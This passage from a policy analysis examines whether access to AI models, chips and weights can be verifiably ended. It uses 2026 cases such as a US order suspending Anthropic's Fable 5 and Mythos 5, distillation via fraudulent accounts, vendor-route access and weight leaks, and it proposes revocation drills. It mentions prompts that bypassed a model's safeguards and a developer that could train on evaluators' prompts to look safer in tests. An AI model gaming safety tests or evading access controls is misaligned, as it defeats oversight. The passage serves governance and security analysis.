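The contracts for the next users are easy to forget. An operator will want to rent out 500 chips again quickly, and if a firm founded in January takes all of them on 18 February, the official should find out who owns it and who it trains models for. Similarly, if a reseller with 200 chips turns out to serve the same Chinese group, the group has access to 900 chips, or 14.4 million TPP, even though the operator has carried out the cut correctly.

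### Making the hours add up

Compute accounting would let the official test those records against each other. It means checking that declared workloads add up to all the computing a set of chips could have done. Baker and colleagues include it in their proposal for six layers of verification. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistle-blower programmes. The proposal is meant for states checking each other's use of thousands of chips, but the same arithmetic applies to a rental company.

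The Thai operator's accounts for the 30 days from 18 February to 19 March might look like this:

| Use of the 3,000 chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Customer with the Chinese parent, 700 chips | 504,000 |
| All other customers, from their bills | 1,296,000 |
| Tests and repairs | 60,000 |
| Idle | 156,000 |
| Total declared | 2,016,000 |
| Total available (3,000 chips × 720 hours) | 2,160,000 |
| Unexplained | 144,000 |

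The unexplained hours equal 200 chips running all month. They may come from a broken meter or unrecorded repairs. But if the same 200 chips ran for all of those hours, and the old customer was using them in January, somebody most likely forgot to cancel a reservation. The customer would then have had 900 chips after the deadline. The test is simpler for the evaluator's 64 chips. The firm's entry should be zero after 17:00 on 29 May, and any busy hour that no other customer paid for needs an explanation.

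A dishonest operator could fill the gap by declaring the hours idle, but power readings can help expose this. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts when busy and perhaps 100 when idle. If the chips spent all 156,000 "idle" hours in the table at full load, they would have used about 94,000 kilowatt-hours more than declared, roughly 6% of what all 3,000 could draw in the month. Extra cooling in hot weather could hide that difference in the bill for a whole building, but meters on each rack would show it much more clearly.

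The operator could also hide the hours inside another customer's job. Suppose a customer declares that it used 600 chips all month to train a model with 20 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the job needs about 4.2 × 10^23 operations. At 40% of peak speed, 400 chips could have done that, leaving 200 free for somebody else. But 600 chips running at 27% of peak speed would also have taken the whole month, and poorly written training code can be that slow. The official could tell which had happened by rerunning a short part of the job and timing it. That would require the customer's code and data, which few customers would share willingly and the operator may have no right to demand.

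Checking that the accounts balance will not reveal a customer that uses its own allocation on someone else's behalf. If an Australian company rents 500 chips, pays for every hour and trains a model for the Chinese group, the accounts will still balance. The official would have to learn about the arrangement from the ownership file, the Australian company's contracts, or an employee who reports it.

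## The case that confirmation is out of reach or costs too much

The Australian company's arrangement would pass every check on the operator's accounts. Sceptics expect that users will always find workarounds like this, even more so for files than for chips. Several add that trying to close every gap is itself harmful. They agree on little else, with some concerned about open software, some about national independence and some about privacy.

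### One surviving copy

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in July 2026 that "you cannot effectively ban digital products, especially from bad actors". He was writing about open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the argument also applies to weights that a developer hands over for a limited term. The developer has to get every copy deleted, because one remaining copy is enough to keep using the model.

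Suppose a developer lends a model to 20 organisations, and each has a 95% chance of deleting every copy it holds. The chance that no copy survives is about 36%. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to only 82%. In either case, the developer can't tell whether a copy survives.

One reply to the sceptics is that a surviving copy does harm only if somebody uses it or passes it on, and many surviving copies will be forgotten backups. Also, among 20 organisations, raising the rate of successful deletion from 95% to 99% cuts the expected number that still have a copy from one to 0.2. That fivefold reduction in risk may well be worth paying for, even though the sceptics are right that nobody can promise that every copy is gone.

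### Training a substitute on the answers

A user who deletes every file may still keep what they gained from the access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it uses them to argue for export controls. Closing accounts had limited effect because the resellers who supplied the access replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Revocation works against a customer whose identity is known, but much less well against one who can return under another name.

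It is less clear how well a model trained on such answers can replace the original. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, suggests that training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, could cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Ho calls the evidence patchy. In one of his examples, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. Ho thinks developers probably still need to do their own large-scale training by trial and error. Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks distillation explains at most a small part of the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

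Ho's figures also show that a small group of users would have to be conspicuous to collect enough answers to distil a model. He reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic puts MiniMax's share at over 13 million exchanges, which would average roughly 7,700 tokens each. At that rate, 4 billion tokens would take about 520,000 exchanges. To collect that many in 90 days, each of the evaluator's four accounts would have to send a request every minute, day and night. A cap of 500 requests a day per account would limit the firm to about a third of that number. The provider therefore has a good defence when there are only a few named users, but it has to apply it during the term because it cannot take the answers back on 29 May.

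### How far behind open-weight models are

Users could also wait for a free model of the same quality. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient test, and requiring the open model's central score to be higher would raise the lag to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the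 leading companies don't always release their best models.

Other estimates vary with the model and the skill. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but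 this doesn't refute Amodei because general benchmarks don't test hacking.

The table shows how long a copy of a model that a user secretly keeps after authorisation expires would remain better than any model that is free to download.

| Assumed lag | Expiry 1 month after the model's release | Expiry 6 months after | Expiry 2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 2 months | No time; open models caught up 3 months earlier | No time; 21 months earlier |
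| 4 months (Epoch AI, general ability) | 3 months | No time; 2 months earlier | No time; 20 months earlier |
| 7 months (top of the range from AISI, hacking) | 6 months | 1 month | No time; 17 months earlier |
| 12 months (top of Amodei's range, hacking) | 11 months | 6 months | No time; 12 months earlier |

If authorisation expires two years after a model's release, open models will have caught up by every estimate, so the sceptics are right, at least if the aim is to keep a capability out of someone's hands. A developer might still want the copy deleted for other reasons, such as stopping a rival from studying how the model was built. If authorisation expires one month after release, enforcement delays access to the capability by two to 11 months. The delay is longer for an unreleased model like the evaluator's. If the developer released it on 29 June, a copy kept since 29 May would stay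 ahead of open models for about five months, assuming Epoch's four-month lag. Strict checks therefore make most sense for new models, and a developer could relax them once an open model has caught up.

These are averages, so any one dangerous ability may arrive sooner or later than the rest. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

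### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Lambert largely agrees, calling the lag a "natural buffer" in Interconnects. He thinks it very safe for the strongest models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. He sees this only as a delay, because he expects open models to cross every important threshold eventually. However, an expiry date on a new model only needs to provide a delay.

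A few months won't help everyone. A software company can use the time to find and fix its flaws, but a hospital with old machines may not be able to do much. SaferAI's Papadatos similarly argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

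Defenders of expiry also point out that few people can run the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, published a configuration that lists 64 or more AI chips. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article, puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top, and the best for a single GPU 23 points below. At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $92,000 for 30 days, which keeps out a lone amateur but not a well-funded criminal group. The hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier within a year.

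The argument is different for compute allocations, because a free model is no use to someone who has no hardware to run it on. As better weights become public, ending a former customer's access to 64 chips may matter more, even as ending expired access to an old model's weights matters less.

### Access that someone else can end

Other sceptics fear that revocation will work too well. When a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, 2026). Gomez has an interest here, since Cohere competes with American suppliers. But Canada's government had gained access to one of the models, Mythos, only that month, and lost it because of a dispute it had no part in.

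RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the episode will strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it depends on. The European Commission had just proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that aims to "reduce critical external dependencies" (Solicitors Journal, 2026). In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Poorer countries may turn to open weights instead. Singapore, though wealthy, already bases its national programme on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models.

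Open weights appeal to these users because nobody can take them away. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. No supplier could have switched GLM-5.2 off during the attack. If strict expiry drives customers to such models, grantors will have good control over a shrinking share of users. US policy may add to this shift, since the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

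Critics also object to Anthropic's power. By choosing who could use Mythos before general release, the company decided who could prepare for attacks by similar models. Critics say this made a private company the arbiter of a strategic technology, with no agreed criteria or outside accountability. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and how those left out can appeal. It doesn't think giving the choice to Washington resolves these questions. A US executive order of June 2026 gives the government early access to models above a classified threshold, whereas the EU's AI Act at least sets out officials' powers of access in a published law.

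Much of this is an objection to withdrawal at will. If both sides agree in March that access will end on 29 May, the user has time to find a replacement. A grant can also list the grounds for ending access early, require notice and name someone to hear an appeal. Solicitors Journal advises customers to negotiate for notice, quick restoration of service and the right to leave without penalty. Large customers can get such terms, but suppliers' standard contracts often treat a government order as an event outside the supplier's control. The supplier may then stop the service, while the customer usually still has to pay.

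But no contract can stop a government from issuing another order like the one in June. A country that wants protection from such an order needs its own model, or a copy that no foreign power can disable. A grantor that insists on being able to end access can't provide such a copy. Better verification doesn't resolve this conflict, and a permanent grant to a trusted ally may sometimes be the better choice.

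### What access records reveal about users

To confirm that no unauthorised person is using a model, a provider has to know who its users are. Anthropic, for example, used request metadata, which is information about a request and not its text, to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The same methods could identify a journalist, or a researcher who is looking for flaws in Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters had used those routes most, so the honest majority in each group now has to prove more to get access.

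Stored prompts expose more. The evaluator's prompts would show the developer which dangerous abilities the firm tests for and how. A developer that trained on them could make its next model look safer in those tests than it is. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' histories. Users who run open weights can avoid sharing their prompts with the developer, as AISI did when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro without using the makers' services.

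A provider can verify an end date from a record of credentials and times, without stored prompts. The evaluator could give its four engineers code names and keep the list of real names itself. A checker would then see that engineer 3's last successful request was at 16:52 on 29 May, without learning who that was or what they had asked.

This still has drawbacks. Times and network addresses can identify people, as they did with the DeepSeek researchers, so the provider should delete those records too after a fixed period. Distillation is also harder to detect if the provider keeps no prompts. Anthropic recognised it partly because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Customers with confidential work can reasonably accept a record of times and credentials but refuse one that includes their prompts, and the provider then has to rely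 on limiting the number of requests.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Sceptics can also point to the 1990s, when the United States, Britain and others used export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread around the world. The US government investigated him for exporting "munitions" but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In January 2000 it relaxed the rules so that companies could export most retail encryption products after a review.

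According to Solicitors Journal, US export controls on encryption failed because strong encryption had become freely available worldwide, so the rules held back American companies without making anyone much safer. Internet connections now routinely use algorithms that would have been illegal to export under those rules. The controls also created a weakness that outlasted them. American companies had built deliberately weakened encryption into products for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to fall back on it. An off switch in every AI chip could create a similar weakness for attackers to exploit.

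Solicitors Journal describes two obvious differences between AI models and the encryption software PGP. Developers host the leading closed models, so they can cut users off, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody could have cut off people who already had PGP. The largest models also need a data centre, whereas PGP ran on a home computer. According to the journal, neither difference offers much protection against a hostile state, which can afford the hardware and may steal the weights. It adds that open models are weakening both differences.

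Models also become outdated much faster than encryption software. Controls on PGP had to hold for years to achieve anything, because a copy kept protecting its owner's messages for that long. Controls on a stolen or retained model have to hold only until it falls behind newer ones, which may happen within months. The comparison with PGP fits best where a developer hands over weights that run on a single server and expects to get them back two years later.

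## Can access be cut off completely and for the right people?

Several cut-offs in 2026 give some idea of how well a developer can end access to a model it hosts. A cut-off's speed is the time from the decision to the last successful request. A cut-off is complete if everyone who should lose access does, and precise if everyone still entitled to access keeps it. Precision is usually the hardest to achieve, because a developer can end access quickly and completely by switching the model off for everyone.

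### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as applying "until further notice" to any destination worldwide and any "foreign person".

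The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In *A warning from Amazon*, Nolan (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan also describes several calls between the two sides, so the 90-minute deadline probably came at the end of a longer dispute.

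Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 pm Eastern time as the moment the order arrived. Notices from four companies show roughly how the shutdown spread:

- At 8:50 pm, Claude's status page reported that Anthropic had suspended access, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).
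- At 9:26 pm, Amazon told its Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves the notice.
- At what was probably 11:04 pm, Notion, an office app that offered Fable 5 inside its own product, disabled it. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) logs this at 3:04 am on 13 June, without a time zone.
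- At 4:25 am, Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing. The notice is in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

These are the times of the announcements, which make different claims. Anthropic announced at 8:50 pm, three and a half hours after the order, that it had suspended access, so its own service had presumably stopped by then. Amazon reported a request to revoke access but didn't say when it finished. Only Netlify reported refused requests, which are the best evidence of the four, but it did so 11 hours after the order and didn't say when the refusals began. If the 90 minutes ran from 5:21 pm, they ended at 6:51 pm, two hours before Anthropic's status notice. Anthropic may still have met the deadline, because a company may well switch off a model before updating its status page. A regulator would need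 the time of the last successful request, which nobody has published.

The letter doesn't seem to have asked for a sworn statement or a report that access had ended. According to News Times, Lutnick set out how to apply for a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that the licence requirement would last until another letter replaced it. Neither account mentions a statement or report of that kind.

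AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* describes one outside check, a monitor that tried Fable 5 every five minutes, both directly through Anthropic and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It didn't depend on Anthropic's word, and it would have detected the model's return on either route within minutes. It couldn't test Mythos 5, which was never public, or the versions of Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

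The monitor also couldn't detect whether access had ended inside Anthropic. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may work directly with the weights. Anthropic said in its statement that it was removing access for all users, but not how it cut off its own staff. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, employees' direct use of weights probably counts as a release of technology under export law, while a customer's chat probably does not. The public therefore has the least evidence that access ended for foreign employees, the group for which the order had the firmest legal basis.

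### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is plausible, because a user's internet address only suggests a location, and the order covered a German engineer in Ohio but not her American colleague at the next desk. Checking passports wouldn't be enough either, because the rules treat lawful permanent residents of the United States like citizens. The letter named destinations as well as people, so its wording might have covered even an American using Fable 5 from Rome.

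Cutting off the right people is harder when the customer is a business, because Anthropic may know which company holds an account but not which employee typed a question. A program that sends requests overnight has no nationality. Checking the account holder's documents would not have identified the people using the account.

Suppose a developer has a million accounts in the United States, 50,000 of them belonging to foreign nationals whom an order covers. An identity check that classifies 99% of each group correctly would let 500 foreign nationals keep access and wrongly shut out 9,500 people who were entitled to it. Switching the model off for everybody would cut off all the foreign nationals, but also all 950,000 entitled users. If a company faces criminal penalties for leaving foreign nationals with access and none for shutting out entitled users, it will nearly always choose the shutdown.

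A developer that checked its users' status when they signed up could cut off the right ones much faster, but it would then hold everyone's identity documents in case such an order came. The check would also have to record the fact the order depends on, since confirming a customer's name and age doesn't show whether she is a permanent resident.

There is also a dispute about who should have lost access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order departs from Commerce's long-standing opinions on remote computing. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable's users never saw its weights, design or source code. It concludes that if using the model is not a "release" of technology, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada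 sued to have the order set aside. If the customer's lawyers are right, a cut-off that followed the order exactly would still have taken access from people entitled to it.

### Whether the order covered Mythos Preview

Some testers still had access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after 12 June. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not release it to the public, because it feared that attackers would use the model before software makers had tested it against their own defences. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the first users included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme began with roughly 50 partners and that about 150 more organisations were added on 2 June.

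The order almost certainly didn't cover Mythos Preview, so the testers who kept access to it were not a gap in the shutdown. News Times quotes a sentence from the letter that refers only to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could be read to include Mythos Preview. But Harvard Law Review quotes another part that names "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and Anthropic announced that access to all its other models would continue.

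Even a complete cut-off may achieve little. A foreign employee of a Glasswing partner lost access to Mythos 5 but could, on this reading, keep using a model that the partners had already used to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also reports that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one piece of attack code that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but if it is right, foreign nationals who lost access to two products on 12 June still had the ability that had prompted the order.

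The access register should record exact model versions so that a cut-off can be checked. An administrator who saw only "Mythos" in the register would not have known whether to disable the April model too.

### From nationality to a list of organisations

Two weeks later the government restored some users' access to Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, using a list of organisations with no nationality check. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported on 26 June that more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, which lifted the licence requirement for the institutions listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

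This rule was much easier to apply because Anthropic knows which organisation holds an account, so it could work through the annex and restore each organisation's access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. If he had removed a bank, Anthropic would have had to cut off one customer, without checking anyone's nationality. A Canadian engineer at a listed company was now allowed to use Mythos 5. Although the order had never been aimed at Americans, an American at a Glasswing partner outside the annex presumably still couldn't use it.

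On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may bring the controls back if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change. Access to both models is therefore conditional but has no end date, and Anthropic could receive another order of the same kind at any time.

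Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a Japanese software company's test of the model on Amazon's service that day. Notion's outage ended that evening after 18 days and 19 hours. Proving that access has returned is far easier than proving that it has ended, because one successful request shows that a model is back, but repeated failures on one route don't show that every other route is closed.

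The Record reported that Mythos 5 came back only for vetted US organisations, even though the controls had ended. According to Techzine, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got the model only after months of negotiation that began in late May. From 30 June, then, Anthropic's own choices and its talks with the government kept people out, rather than the June order. A log of refused requests would look the same in both periods, so a checker also needs to know which rule applied on each date.

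Fable 5 did not return on 18 June, although some accounts say it did. Tech Jack Solutions published that date, along with a claim that Anthropic had introduced nationality-based controls, but later withdrew both. A letter from four members of Congress dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), refers to the model's "continued unavailability". The date matters because a return that day would have meant that Anthropic had learned to separate users by nationality within six days. There is no good evidence that it had done so by then or later in June.

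### Contractors and software built on the model

A list of authorised organisations limits access only as well as each organisation controls its own people. In April, outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, though how they did it isn't public. They had no authorisation that could expire, so an end date would not have caught them. If the report is right, the requests came through an authorised vendor, and Anthropic might have seen nothing unusual in its own register. Any of the 100-odd institutions in the June annex could have had the same problem.

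Software built on a model raises a similar difficulty. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company's foreign employees may reach a restricted model without logging in to it, because an internal tool or automated agent sends their requests there. The firm advises companies to find every such connection, checking model aliases, which are names that can point to whichever version is newest, and fallback settings, which choose another model when the first one fails. It also advises them to ask suppliers whether requests could still go to a suspended model, and to record when access stopped and which model replaced it.

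Most of this advice would have made little difference to who could use Fable 5 during the worldwide shutdown, because forgotten connections failed once Anthropic and the cloud companies refused all requests. The advice matters more when access is partial. Suppose a listed company had put Mythos 5 into a security tool and also supplied that tool to a subsidiary in another country. Every request would have arrived with the listed company's key, so Anthropic would have had the same problem as with any shared account.

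The developer can reduce this risk by requiring a separate key for each tool and each subsidiary. It could then disable only the subsidiary's key. The developer would still depend on the customer to use the keys honestly, so a regulator who wants a precise cut-off may have to inspect both.

### Telling the users to stop

The US government had already tried to end its own use of Claude by ordering its users to stop. Gold writes in CNN's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that President Trump directed the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic's products when his administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) dates the label to March.

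Not all the agencies stopped. On 21 April, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) cited two sources who said that some agencies were using Mythos Preview, although the government's main cyber-defence agency was not. Gold reported in June that parts of the government had found a workaround, especially after Mythos came out. Two weeks later, the administration approved federal agencies, among other institutions, for Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the workaround broke the directive or relied on an exception to it, so the continued use may reflect changing policy as much as disobedience.

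An order to many users is harder to verify than an order to one provider. Anthropic could disable a model from its own systems within hours. A government department that has to stop using Claude must find its direct contracts, its staff's accounts, the Claude models it rents through a cloud company, and other suppliers' software that uses Claude. The department could close its main account, report that it had complied, and still be sending requests through a contractor's program.

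To check such an order, an official would need a deadline and a signed statement from each agency, covering what it buys through others as well. Anthropic and the cloud companies could then compare those statements with the government accounts still sending requests. Anthropic was contesting the label and wanted to keep the customers, so it would have had little reason to volunteer the comparison. The government would have had to ask for it, even though the result might have shown that some agencies had not complied.

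### One customer, and the wrong customers

Cutting off a single named company ought to be easier than either of these. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later. That is long enough for Cursor to move its users to other models and for OpenAI to find every key Cursor holds.

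The hard part is deciding what counts as Cursor's access. OpenAI could disable the company's own keys in minutes, but programmers might still be able to use OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering personal OpenAI keys, and Cursor might also get the models through a reseller. Anyone with a copy of Cursor could test the cut-off by choosing an OpenAI model, first through Cursor's own connection and then with a personal key. If the second request worked, OpenAI would have ended Cursor's contract but not the use of its models in Cursor. That would be a failure only if OpenAI had meant to end both.

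OpenAI also accidentally removed access that August from security researchers it had already vetted. It was not acting on a government order. The usual checks miss this kind of error because reconciliation starts from the credentials that still work. To find wrongly excluded users, the analyst has to start from the register, pick people with current grants, and check that their requests succeed.

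The table compares the cases. "Warning" means the time between the announcement or order and the moment when access was supposed to end.

| Case | Who decided, and the warning | Who lost access | Who kept it or got it back | Published evidence of the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department; 90 minutes, by one account | Every customer | More than 100 listed institutions got Mythos 5 back from 26 June; Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Status notices, Netlify's failed requests, one outside monitor |
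| Federal use of Anthropic's products, around March | President Trump, in an order to agencies | Agencies that complied | Some agencies, through a workaround | Press reports, which show that some use continued |
| Mythos Preview through a vendor, April | Nobody; the outsiders had no grant to withdraw | The outsiders, if Anthropic closed their route | Project Glasswing's partners | Anthropic said it was investigating |
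| Vetted security researchers, August | OpenAI, by accident; none | People who were entitled to access | Nobody was supposed to lose it | Doesn't apply, since access should have continued |
| Cursor, proposed for 12 November | OpenAI; 76 days | Cursor, under the plan | OpenAI's other customers | The announcement, which gave a date in advance |

The June shutdown is the best evidence for keeping weights on the provider's systems. Within half a day, Anthropic had withdrawn a model used around the world, and the companies that passed it on had either done the same or had their requests refused. No other approach has a comparable result. But the shutdown is weak evidence that a provider can remove only the people who should lose access, because Anthropic didn't try to. The smaller cases suggest that selective removal gets harder when the people to be removed don't match entries on a customer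 list. A named company is fairly easy to cut off, but foreign nationals and outsiders using a vendor's account are not.

### Revocation drills

Companies could produce much better evidence, without waiting for an emergency, by holding revocation drills and publishing the results. Suppose an outside body opens 600 test accounts across a developer's app, its API, three cloud companies and a few resellers, under names the developer can't recognise in advance. On an agreed day, the body gives the developer a list of 300 accounts to cut off. The other 300 should keep working. The body sends a request from every account once a minute and records the response.

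The body would measure speed, completeness and precision separately. For speed, it should publish the longest cutoff time as well as the average. If 299 accounts stopped within ten minutes and one agent kept running for 11 hours, the average would be about 12 minutes, which would not reveal the 11-hour delay. For completeness, the body would count how many of the first 300 accounts still worked after an hour and after a day. For precision, it would count how many of the other 300 had stopped working.

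A test that finds no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If 1% of cut-offs failed at random, a test of 300 accounts would catch at least one failure about 95% of the time. Finding none in 300 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accounts. Each access route also needs enough test accounts. If only 60 are on one cloud company's service, finding no failures there is good evidence only that the failure rate on that service is below about 5%.

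A drill for an order like Lutnick's would need real people. The body could recruit volunteers whose legal status it had already confirmed, including permanent residents with foreign passports and employees who share a company's key. If the developer removed the right volunteers within hours and wrongly blocked only a few, the government would have little reason to accept a worldwide shutdown next time. If the developer wrongly blocked hundreds, officials would know before writing such an order that it would in practice cut off everybody.

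Drills have limits. A developer that knows the date of a drill can put its best engineers on duty, so the body should announce only the month. Test accounts also show only what happens on the access routes that somebody thought to include. To look for something like the vendor incident, the body would have to hire testers to try to get in through contractors after the deadline, with the contractors' consent. A mistake during a drill could also cut off real customers, as a mistake by OpenAI did in August outside a drill, so it makes sense to start with a few dozen accounts.

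If several developers held drills and 5% of the accounts meant to be cut off still worked a day later, keeping weights on the provider's systems would look much less secure than its defenders claim. If nearly all of those accounts stopped within minutes and nearly every entitled user stayed connected, sceptics could no longer argue that hosted access is impossible to end cleanly. They could still object that a government shouldn't have this power over other countries' hospitals and companies.

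## Can anyone show that no copy of the weights remains?

In a revocation drill, a tester sends a request and checks that it fails. This method can't detect a copy of the weights on an unknown disk. Evidence about whether a copy remains has to come from the machines that held the weights, the links out of the building, the chips that might run the model, or the copy itself if somebody publishes it.

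### Two leaks and a classified supercomputer

Meta approved researchers case by case before letting them download LLaMA in February 2023, but the weights soon appeared on 4chan. CyberScoop reported that copies then spread by torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone asked to add the torrent link to Meta's research page on GitHub. In June, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability".

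Even if Meta had then asked every approved researcher to delete the weights, and all of them had proved they did so, copies would still have circulated by torrent. A check at the end of a term comes too late to prevent a leak in the first few weeks.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed the January 2024 leak of a Mistral model on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Until he spoke, users could only guess whether Mistral had released the model on purpose. The file was a compressed copy of an old model built on Meta's Llama 2. It still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's download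 page, one user called the model stolen while others congratulated Mistral on the publicity.

Both leaks were discovered because somebody published the copy. If the employee had kept it on a drive at home, Mistral would probably never have known.

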